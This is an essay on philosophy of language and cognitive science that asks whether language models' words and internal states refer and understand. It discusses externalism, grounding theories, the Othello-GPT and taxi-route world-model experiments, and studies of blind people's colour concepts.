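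### Libraries, librarians and Marion Starlight

A photocopier also preserves what words refer to, and nobody thinks it intends anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. They ask whether this view can explain how a model's sentences mean anything.

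When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", she refers to the poet, and the word also refers to him in every printed copy of her book. If a faulty photocopier duplicates a page by accident, the word on the duplicate still refers to him, even if nobody ever reads it. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's reference basic and the copies' reference derivative. Derivative reference differs from the derived meaning that doubters usually have in mind, which comes from an interpreter rather than an author.

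But language models produce sentences that nobody wrote before. Imagine a much simpler program that copies single words at random from a pile of books. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word refers as it did in the book it came from, but the sentence means nothing, because nothing about the books determined how the words were combined. A program that takes a sentence and swaps one name for another might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a sentence that someone wrote.

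A grammatical sentence can be nonsense, so preserving grammar isn't generally enough for new sentences to inherit meaning from old ones. Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve intelligibility. Models trained on sensible text almost always produce sensible text, and models trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish. So a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning, as a photocopy does, even if the model has no mind.

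They then present a problem for this view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It told them about "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model had no earlier use to copy.

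Human intentions might enter at another point. The people who rated the model's answers in training could supply them, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such ratings could also do the task well enough. The model's makers could intend its words to refer, just as the maker of a very precise thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including readings nobody has thought about. But if another team had built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if its words meant nothing. The user who wrote the prompt could supply the intentions, but the prompt might have come from a random generator. Lederman and Mahowald find an appeal to the reader most promising, though a reader could just as easily interpret words the wind had blown into the sand.

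Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A falling apple doesn't meet this test, because gravity explains its fall as simply as a desire would and predicts more. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should be more confident that language models have intentions.

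They are right that the example is evidence on those terms, but a follower of Searle, who gives interpretationism almost no chance, will hardly change his mind. A defender of the library view can also resist the case of the random prompt, because it isn't obvious that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone if nobody wrote the prompt and nobody reads the answer.

Mandelkern and Linzen's account of derivative reference looks sound for ordinary names, but that kind of reference proves little about understanding. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, but the photocopier doesn't refer to him and has no thoughts about him. Mandelkern and Linzen make the same distinction between a model's words and the model itself, and they defend only the claim that the words refer. The symbol-grounding objection also concerns a model's internal states, and a word's history doesn't show that anything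 inside the model is about Shakespeare.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the question about internal states the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind. They think much of the confusion about it comes from using "grounding" for five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
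|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it represents | "elm" and elms |
| Sensorimotor | a word and perceptions or actions | "elm" and the look and feel of the bark |
| Relational | a word and other words | "elm" and "tree" |
| Communicative | two speakers' interpretations | checking that we both mean the tree by the gate |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of information | "elm" and an entry in a plant database |

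They think only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds do not explain what connects a mental image, another word or a database entry to elms.

They set two conditions for it, which they take from mainstream theories of representation. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and selection must have favoured the state because it carries that information. Selection makes error possible, as with the frog's response to flies. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but we have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore malfunctioning, but a silent one need not be. Learning can select states in a similar way within one lifetime.

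Language models can meet the information condition indirectly. What people write depends on how things are, so text carries information about the world, and a model's states can come to carry it too. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on indirect information, since few of us have been near any.

The selection condition is harder to meet, because a base model is trained only to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training. Suppose judges repeatedly choose the more accurate of two answers. When the question is who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, they choose the answer that names Gödel over the one that names Peano. Over many thousands of pairs, training strengthens internal states that help the model get facts right. Those states now have the function of tracking facts, so when the model later names Peano, it has made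 a mistake by a standard that depends on what the two men did. The model can be wrong quite often and still have grounded states, just as a defective heart still has the function of pumping.

More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone can sometimes select for such states. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main evidence comes from models trained on records of board games.

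### Who does the selecting?

The judges in this example reward answers they believe are accurate, so if they all share Luke's mistake, training will favour "Peano". One could therefore say that the function of the model's states is to track the judges' opinions. A related objection is that the model only borrows its link to the world from the people who rate its answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model depends on people for its link to the world. They distinguish between how a state got its meaning, which may involve other people, and whether it now has meaning independently of anyone's interpretation. You learned about uranium from teachers, but your thoughts about it are still your own. This answers the objection that the model's meaning is borrowed, but it doesn't settle whether the model's states track facts or opinions. When judges check answers carefully, their opinions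 usually match the facts, and tracking the facts may be the best explanation of what training favoured. That explanation is much weaker if judges go by what sounds right. Training on programs that must pass tests doesn't rely on judges' opinions at all, though the facts it involves are mostly about code.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning, when base models are already so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since simple animals have states that represent things and a sophisticated system might have none.

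Their account also has a consequence that is harder to accept. If a network's random weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two would give the same answers to every question, but the random network's states would represent nothing because it has no history of selection. They accept this, and point out that the same theories imply the same about "Swampman", an exact copy of a person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The account therefore treats people and machines alike, and someone who is sure that Swampman would be thinking about his lunch has a reason to reject it for both.

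### Cameras, bodies and agents

On this account, a camera or a body matters only if it affects what training selects. CLIP was rewarded in training for matching pictures with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond them. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody retrains the language model when the robot drops a cup, so the robot doesn't change what the model's states represent. A body therefore isn't sufficient for referential grounding, and if training for accuracy works as Coelho Mollo and Millière say, it isn't necessary either.

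Success and failure in the world do change some models. In a 2026 article about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from combinations of images, language, and the robot's own position and movements. Training keeps some of the models' internal states because they help the robot do what it is supposed to do. This training comes much closer to what Harnad asks for, though he would also require a far wider range of abilities.

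They raise two further problems about current systems. An agent may combine several language models with a memory, a search tool and a program that runs code, and it is unclear which part has the representations, or whether only the whole does. A model's states may also represent things that don't match any human concept, because training rewards models for different things than evolution and upbringing reward in us. A state that we label "elm" might then be about something in the world other than elms.

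### Thermometers and sheepdogs

In a comment on the article, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature although the thermometer understands nothing, and that more complicated causal connections would not change this in principle. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, sharpens the objection with the example of a controller, such as the device that holds an oven at a set temperature. Engineers choose and tune the controller's internal states because those states guide it to success. He asks why a language model's states should have meaning if the controller's don't, since people judge the success in both cases.

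Part of the answer is that Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything, so a thermometer's lack of understanding doesn't count against their view. They also require both correlation and selection. This excludes a puddle that freezes when it gets cold, but not Kryszak's controller, which people selected for responding to temperature.

The best answer to Kryszak is that selection by people can still produce states with a meaning of their own. Shepherds bred sheepdogs by judging which ones worked well and keeping those. Yet something in a sheepdog's brain tracks where the sheep are, and it is about the sheep whatever the shepherd thinks. A critic can reply that dogs already had meaningful states before anyone bred them for herding, and that they have needs of their own, whereas a language model has neither. That may well be an important difference, but it is a separate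 objection, because it no longer depends on who judged the results.

Anyone who gives this answer should probably also accept that an oven controller has a state that represents temperature in a very minimal way. This is less absurd than it sounds if representing something requires little. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention cells in the brain's visual areas that represent edges without understanding or knowing anything about them.

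### What Putnam did not know about elms

If referring takes so little, we learn little about what models understand by showing that they refer as people do. Putnam could refer to elms, but he couldn't have picked out an elm in a wood or told you how its timber differs from beech. Luke refers to Peano but couldn't answer an exam question about him. Externalists chose these examples because the speakers understand so little of what they are talking about. Saying that a chatbot's "elm" is as good as Putnam's therefore compares it with one of the words Putnam understood least.

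The comparison also covers only part of his vocabulary. Putnam borrowed "elm" from people who knew trees well, but he had seen trees himself and hadn't borrowed all his words. A model trained only on text has borrowed every word it uses, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence a substantial difference from living things. If Izzy's words refer, this dependence needn't stop the model's words from referring too. But the model has to rely on experts for "tree", "leaf" and "green" as we do for "elm".

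Rhee accepts the externalist chain but thinks it leaves out what happens when someone uses a word, such as working out from context whether "Paris" means the city in France or the one in Texas. A chain can connect the word to both cities even if the speaker knows nothing about either. A chatbot can do much better than Putnam here, since it can describe the leaves, bark and diseases of elms in detail. This is an advantage in using the word, and both of them could refer to elms without it.

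Externalism therefore weakens the symbol-grounding objection but doesn't show that language models understand what they say. According to the objection, understanding requires intrinsic meaning. If a model's states can have such meaning, the argument that it can't understand fails. But an edge-detecting cell meets the same requirement, so meeting it isn't enough for understanding.

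## The Othello model: does predicting moves produce a board?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on prediction alone can sometimes give a network internal states that track a situation, and that board games are the most plausible case. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, then checked whether its internal states represented the board.

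Two people play Othello on 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and then flips the trapped discs. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which keep changing.

Players can write down a game of Othello as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4". Li and colleagues made each square a token and trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next one. It learned from 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at random. The data did not include the rules, any depiction of a board, or the fact that E3 is next to E4.

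On new games, the trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. The model had not simply memorised games. The researchers trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed about a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board

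To find out whether the network tracked the discs, Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The procedure has four steps.

1. Feed part of a game into the model and record the vector of 512 numbers that one of its layers produces.
2. Use the rules of Othello to work out the true board, and label every square black, white or empty.
3. For each square, train a probe to predict the label from the vector.
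4. Test the probes on positions that were not in their training data.

The simplest probe is linear. For each label, it multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score, then picks the label with the highest score. These probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Slightly more complex probes, which were small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained Othello-GPT.

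The untrained network is a useful control because even random weights preserve some trace of the moves. But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls that the result didn't impress her. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from a record of the moves. The researchers had trained the probes, though not Othello-GPT itself, to report boards. The control doesn't fully rule out this explanation, since a trained network might keep a clearer record of the moves than an untrained one.

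### Changing the board

Even if the network contains a representation of the board, it might not use it. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* illustrates this problem with a story about a crow outside a window that can hear two friends call out their Othello moves but can't see the board. The crow starts calling out legal moves of its own. The friends then find birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the discs in their game. One of them rearranges the seeds while the crow is distracted, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The friends now know that the crow uses the seeds to choose its moves.

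Li and colleagues did something similar to Othello-GPT. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's internal vector until the probe classified the disc as black, without changing the list of moves. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers also draw on information from before the edit and could otherwise undo it. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

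If the edited board allowed nine moves, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit when judged against the same new board. In another 1,000 cases, the edited boards were ones that no legal game can reach, and the averages were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

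This is stronger evidence than reading the board with a probe, because if the probe had computed the board itself, the researchers could not have used it to control the network's moves. The impossible boards also make it hard to argue that the network was recalling similar games.

### A simpler code

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had failed because researchers had trained them to identify discs as black or white. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for the old labels.

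The labels matter so much because a linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, and a disc's colour depends on a product. Let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then s × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white, and no weighted sum of s and t always equals that product.

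The finding largely answers Mitchell's objection, since a linear probe is too simple to work out the board from a list of moves. She and some colleagues tried to disprove the result and failed. Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's board just by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. The model averaged 0.10 errors after they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 after they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without the edit.

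Late in a game, however, the network often settles on the right set of legal moves before the layer where it completes the board. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal by then, so a shortcut could be enough. Mitchell also describes a 2024 project in which student researchers found that the network works out the board by combining many narrow rules. For example, one unit responds if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Some rules conflict, but together they nearly always give the right answer. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements well by adding circles to circles. She doubts that the network's rules would transfer to a larger board.

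Othello-GPT has an internal board that affects its moves, and it seems to build that board using a collection of heuristics, so having a board and using heuristics are compatible.

### A robot's programs

Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on Java code could not learn what the code does. They allowed that it might learn from programs paired with unit tests, which give example inputs and their expected outputs, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret such tests. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested this condition.

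Jin and Rinard's programs steer a robot around a small grid with commands such as "move", "turnRight" and "pickMarker". They trained the model only to predict the next token, using 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands each. Each program followed text showing five grids before the program ran and the same five afterward. After training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

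The training text never showed where the robot was partway through a program. Jin and Rinard therefore probed the model's internal states as it wrote each command, looking for the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. The combined accuracy was 63% for linear probes, 79% for somewhat more powerful ones and 82% for the most powerful.

To check whether the probes were working out the robot's path themselves, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turnRight" and "turnLeft" swapped meanings. In a more drastic version, "turnRight" meant move forward and "move" meant turn left. They ran the same programs under the new meanings, which sent the robot along different paths, and trained new probes to read those paths from the model's original states. If the states were only a record of the commands, a probe could learn the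 new meanings as easily as the original ones.

The probes did worse with the false meanings. For the middle kind of probe, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.7% when left and right were swapped, and to 66.7% in the drastic version. This is evidence that the states contain information about what the commands actually do. But the scores with false meanings are still high, so the probes must also be computing much of the result themselves. Jin and Rinard did not edit the robot's position inside the model, so their experiments show less than the Othello experiments about whether the model uses this information.

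Their result counts against Bender and Koller's condition that developers must equip a model to interpret tests. It doesn't refute the Java example, because the grids gave this model information about what happens when a program runs, and Java code alone would not.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

A model can make legal moves without keeping track of anything. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of game to argue for harder tests.

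Researchers trained networks on taxi rides between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N, NW, E". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes varied slightly to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes. All three nearly always gave a legal next turn. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

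The harder test is about consistency. Suppose that two routes, s₁ and s₂, bring taxis with the same destination to the same corner. The same streets are ahead of both, so

L(s₁) = L(s₂),

where L(s) is the set of legal ways to continue after s. A network that has the right map should therefore accept the same continuations after either route. On this test, which Vafa and colleagues call sequence compression, the networks scored between 5% and 50%.

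The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the wandering network's rides. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. A map drawn from correct rides with random errors inserted at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional slips alone don't explain the result. The researchers then tested detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing half cut it to zero. With half its turns replaced, the wandering network still produced 97% valid routes.

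Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these networks.

| Trained on | Sequence compression score | Intersections that probes could read reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 12.7% |
| Varied routes | 5% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99.6% |

The wandering network had a very good map and used it. When the researchers replaced the internal vector for the taxi's intersection with the vector for another one, the network chose the right turn for the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used vectors for random intersections. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked from the compression test, the network located both taxis at the correct corner, even though it failed the test on 94 of them.

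The network failed because it lost track of its location later in the ride. The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap, and on long rides to distant destinations the signal for the correct one gets weaker. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network proposes a turn that would be legal there. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The choice of network was also part of the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task.

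So Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer from incoherent routes that the wandering network had an incoherent map, but their conclusion about the other two networks stands. They found the same contrast in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed the consistency tests and one trained on championship games failed them. This matters for ordinary language models because people write with a purpose, so their texts are more like championship games than random ones. But the random training sets were also much larger, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from purpose and how much from the amount of data.

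### Kepler or Newton?

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them.

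Their network trained on 10 million simulated sequences of positions and predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it on some examples of the forces on planets and had it predict others. If it had learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best matched these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance.

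They suggest that networks keep the information needed for the next prediction and merge situations that lead to the same prediction. When they trained an Othello network to output whole boards, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring positions were close together. The network learned only an imprecise map of space, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out the force. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as numbers and added some noise during training. A network given 100 earlier positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately.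 A network given only two positions did the reverse. The first network, whose approach resembles Kepler's, made better predictions than the second, whose approach resembles Newton's.

A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned something else that is true. Kepler, who didn't know Newton's law, would have failed too. But he used ellipses for every planet, whereas the original network behaved as if gravity changed from one sample to the next.

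### From games to ordinary text

DeepLearning.AI's *does ai understand the world* calls Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that language models work out what the world is like, and concludes that to some extent they understand it. That is a big inference to draw from a network with a vocabulary of 60 words, all of them names of squares. A list of Othello moves also determines the board completely, whereas a sentence like "She put the cup on the glass table and it broke" leaves open whether the cup or the table broke.

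Models trained on ordinary text have produced more mixed results. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 21% on the consistency test.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses stories in which people move things between boxes. The models it tests tend to gather the relevant sentences when asked about a particular box, rather than update a picture of all the boxes as the story goes on. This may be a sensible way to answer, but it is very different from keeping an up-to-date board, as the crow does on its windowsill.

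Models can also build a representation without using it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) has models infer a network of connected points from examples in the prompt, and uses probes and interventions to test whether they rely on their representation of it for a different task. A few worked examples of the new task help get models to use the representation.

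An intervention meant to change a model's estimate of the current situation might only change its prediction of the next token, because the two overlap. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) raises this problem and tries to separate the two with edits that leave the next-token prediction unchanged. Those edits still had a distinctive effect on the model's later states. The same doubt applies to Othello-GPT, because changing a disc also changes which moves are legal.

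*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a stricter definition. A network uses a world model if it turns its input into a simplified state and computes its output from that state, and if the state isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns a camera image into a simple floor plan and then uses the plan to steer. Othello-GPT is a good candidate for meeting this definition. For ordinary language models, the evidence better supports many partial models of particular situations than one model of the world.

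### Is the state about a board?

The state in Othello-GPT seems to meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. It carries information about the discs, and training preserved it because that information helped to predict legal moves. It can also be wrong, as representation requires.

A follower of Harnad could object that the network's internal state tracks something other than a board equally well. If 64 lamps switched between two colours according to the rules of Othello, a network trained on lists of those lamps would be identical. Even the board could be the other way up, because every legal game stays legal if you rotate the board 180 degrees and rename the squares to match.

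Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that the training data came from Othello and not from lamps. But a program generated those 20 million games without any physical discs or boards. At most, the network's state is about a position in the game, which is an abstract thing defined by the rules. That isn't strange, since two people playing blindfold, by calling out their moves, also think about a position with no board in front of them.

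Othello is a poor guide to words such as "dough" because a position in a game is little more than a pattern of relations, so a system that has learned the relations has learned nearly everything about the position. Dough has physical properties as well, such as being sticky and made of flour. The experiments refute the claim that prediction can produce only surface statistics, but they don't show how a state inside a network could come to be about a particular substance.

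### Would people's maps pass?

People's mental maps are not very coherent either. In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations* (1978), Stevens and Coupe asked people for the direction from San Diego to Reno. Most pointed northeast, apparently because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is northwest of San Diego. In *Inconsistency in Spatial Knowledge* (1983), Moar and Bower found that people judge the angles between familiar streets to be closer to right angles than they are. For three streets that form a triangle, the estimated angles added up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible on a flat map.

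People's understanding of physics is patchy too. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces*, showed students a drawing of a curved tube and asked how a ball would move after leaving it. Many drew a curved path, but the ball would go straight. Some of them had taken physics courses, so knowing Newton's laws doesn't guarantee that people apply them.

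These mistakes don't stop people's thoughts from being about Reno or the streets they live on. So an incoherent map doesn't prove that a network represents nothing, and anyone who uses Vafa's results that way should explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people. Mitchell guesses that people also mix abstract models with bags of heuristics, but that our limited memory forces us to rely more on the abstract models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) even reports that fairly small models kept track of things in stories better than people did.

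The human studies did not use Vafa's tests, though, and the failures differ in degree. Someone who is wrong about Reno can still drive there, whereas a few unexpected turns ruined many of the shortest-route network's journeys. The comparison is partly unfair, because a driver can read street signs, while the network has to work out its position from a list of directions. A person following 60 turns with her eyes shut would probably get lost too, although she would usually know she was lost and could open her eyes to see where she was.

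## Colour without sight: blind people and language models

Colour looks much harder to learn from text than an Othello board is from lists of moves, because it is natural to think that nobody could know what "red" means without having seen something red. John Locke thought so in 1690, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* recounts his story of a blind man who said scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

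People blind from birth hear colour words all their lives without seeing any colours. A model trained only on text is in a similar position with every word. This suggests a version of the symmetry reply. If blind people understand "red" from what others say about it, then a model's lack of eyes is no reason to deny that it understands the word too.

### A circle of colour words

In 1978, the psychologist Gloria Marmor gave 16 blind students 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words such as green and gold, and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity. Multidimensional scaling turns such rankings into a map on which similar colours are close together. For sighted people, the map is roughly Newton's colour circle, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. In an earlier experiment that Marmor (1978) describes, blind people's colour words had formed only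 a warm cluster and a cool one, but her students produced something close to the circle. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* calls Marmor's study one of the best early studies of its kind.

Later results were mixed. In Shepard and Cooper's *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), every totally blind participant's ranking fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision. In *How the Blind “See” Colour* (2017), Saysani again obtained approximate circles from people born blind, who also placed less basic colour terms appropriately.

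Both studies included colour-blind people, who could see some differences between colours but not others. When Shepard and Cooper gave them only the names of colours, they produced the normal circle. When they saw the colours instead, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. Saysani found that printing the names on the coloured cards partly restored the circle. Colour-blind people evidently learn from others that red and green are very different, although the two look similar to them.

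### Measuring agreement

To compare two groups, researchers put each group's similarity ratings into a matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every item, and measure how well the two grids agree. Here is an example with invented ratings from 1 ("not at all similar") to 7 ("nearly the same"). Red is as similar to blue as blue is to red, so a grid for four colours needs only six ratings, one for each pair.

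| Pair | Sighted group | Rank | Blind group | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 6.0 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| green, blue | 5.0 | 2 | 6.0 | 1 | 1 |
| orange, green | 3.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 4 | 1 |
| red, green | 2.0 | 4 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| red, blue | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| orange, blue | 1.0 | 6 | 1.0 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n pairs, the rank correlation is

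ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

which here is 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77. A value of 1 means that both groups put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. To check that a correlation isn't due to chance, researchers shuffle the labels on one grid many times and see how often the shuffled grid agrees as well as the real one.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) used this method with 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people. Each participant sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. A pair of animals scored 1 if both were in the same pile and 0 otherwise. Each group's matrix contained the average score for every pair across the group's members.

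| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| How consistently sighted people described their piles (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because it is the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted people label a pile "white" or "black and white", but their descriptions of shapes are long and vague.

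Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Their answers fit this explanation well. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Blind participants were also more likely than sighted participants to think that sharks have scales, which they do, though the scales are too fine to see easily. Colour is harder to infer from kind, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

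### Why polar bears might be black

Naming the right colour is only part of understanding colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested what 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people knew about colour. According to Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021), half of the blind participants and nearly all of the sighted ones said that bananas are yellow. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

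The researchers then asked participants to imagine exploring a remote island with unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that the islanders used for power. Participants judged how likely the next gem was to be green. The researchers had invented the objects, so nobody could answer from memory. Blind and sighted people still gave similar answers, which depended on whether the object was natural and, if someone had made it, whether its colour had a purpose.

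Their explanations were similar too. About half of each group said that objects like stop signs have their colours by convention, and about a quarter said that the colour makes them easier to see. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who thought polar bears are black and explained that this helps them absorb heat. The participant reasoned well to a wrong answer, which nobody could have got by repeating what sighted people say about polar bears. Marina Bedny, who led the research, told the National Eye Institute that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

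### What Mary learns

A sighted person might reply that blind people know many facts about red but still don't know what it looks like. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she learns every physical fact about colour and vision. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. She seems to learn something new, which is what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis and others replied that Mary gains the ability to recognise and imagine red but doesn't learn a new fact.

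Whichever side is right, Mary seems to have understood the word "red" before she left. She could explain why tomatoes turn red, correct our mistakes about colour vision and sort tomatoes with an instrument that measures light. When she sees the tomato, she can think "So that's what red looks like". This is a discovery only because she already knew what "red" meant and could wonder how it looked.

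Mary knew more about red than most people who see it every day, whereas Putnam could say almost nothing about elms that he would not also have said about beeches. Her use of "red" was therefore unlike his use of "elm", even though each was referring to something that other people could recognise and they could not. Blind people know far less than Mary, but they do know what sort of thing a colour is, what people use colours for and why someone might care whether a shirt matches a pair of trousers. That seems enough for understanding the word, even if they have to ask a friend whether the clothes match.

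People born blind can use the word "red" in conversation, reason with it and explain it to a child, so it is more accurate to say that they understand the word but haven't seen the colour than to say that they don't understand it. Knowing what red looks like is a further kind of knowledge, and without it a blind reader may miss something in a novel's description of a sunset.

Similarity ratings don't test for the experience of colour. If red looked to you the way green looks to me, and all our other colours were swapped to match, we could still give identical ratings. Likewise, even if a language model reproduced the colour circle perfectly, that wouldn't show that it knows what anything looks like.

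### What text contains about the senses

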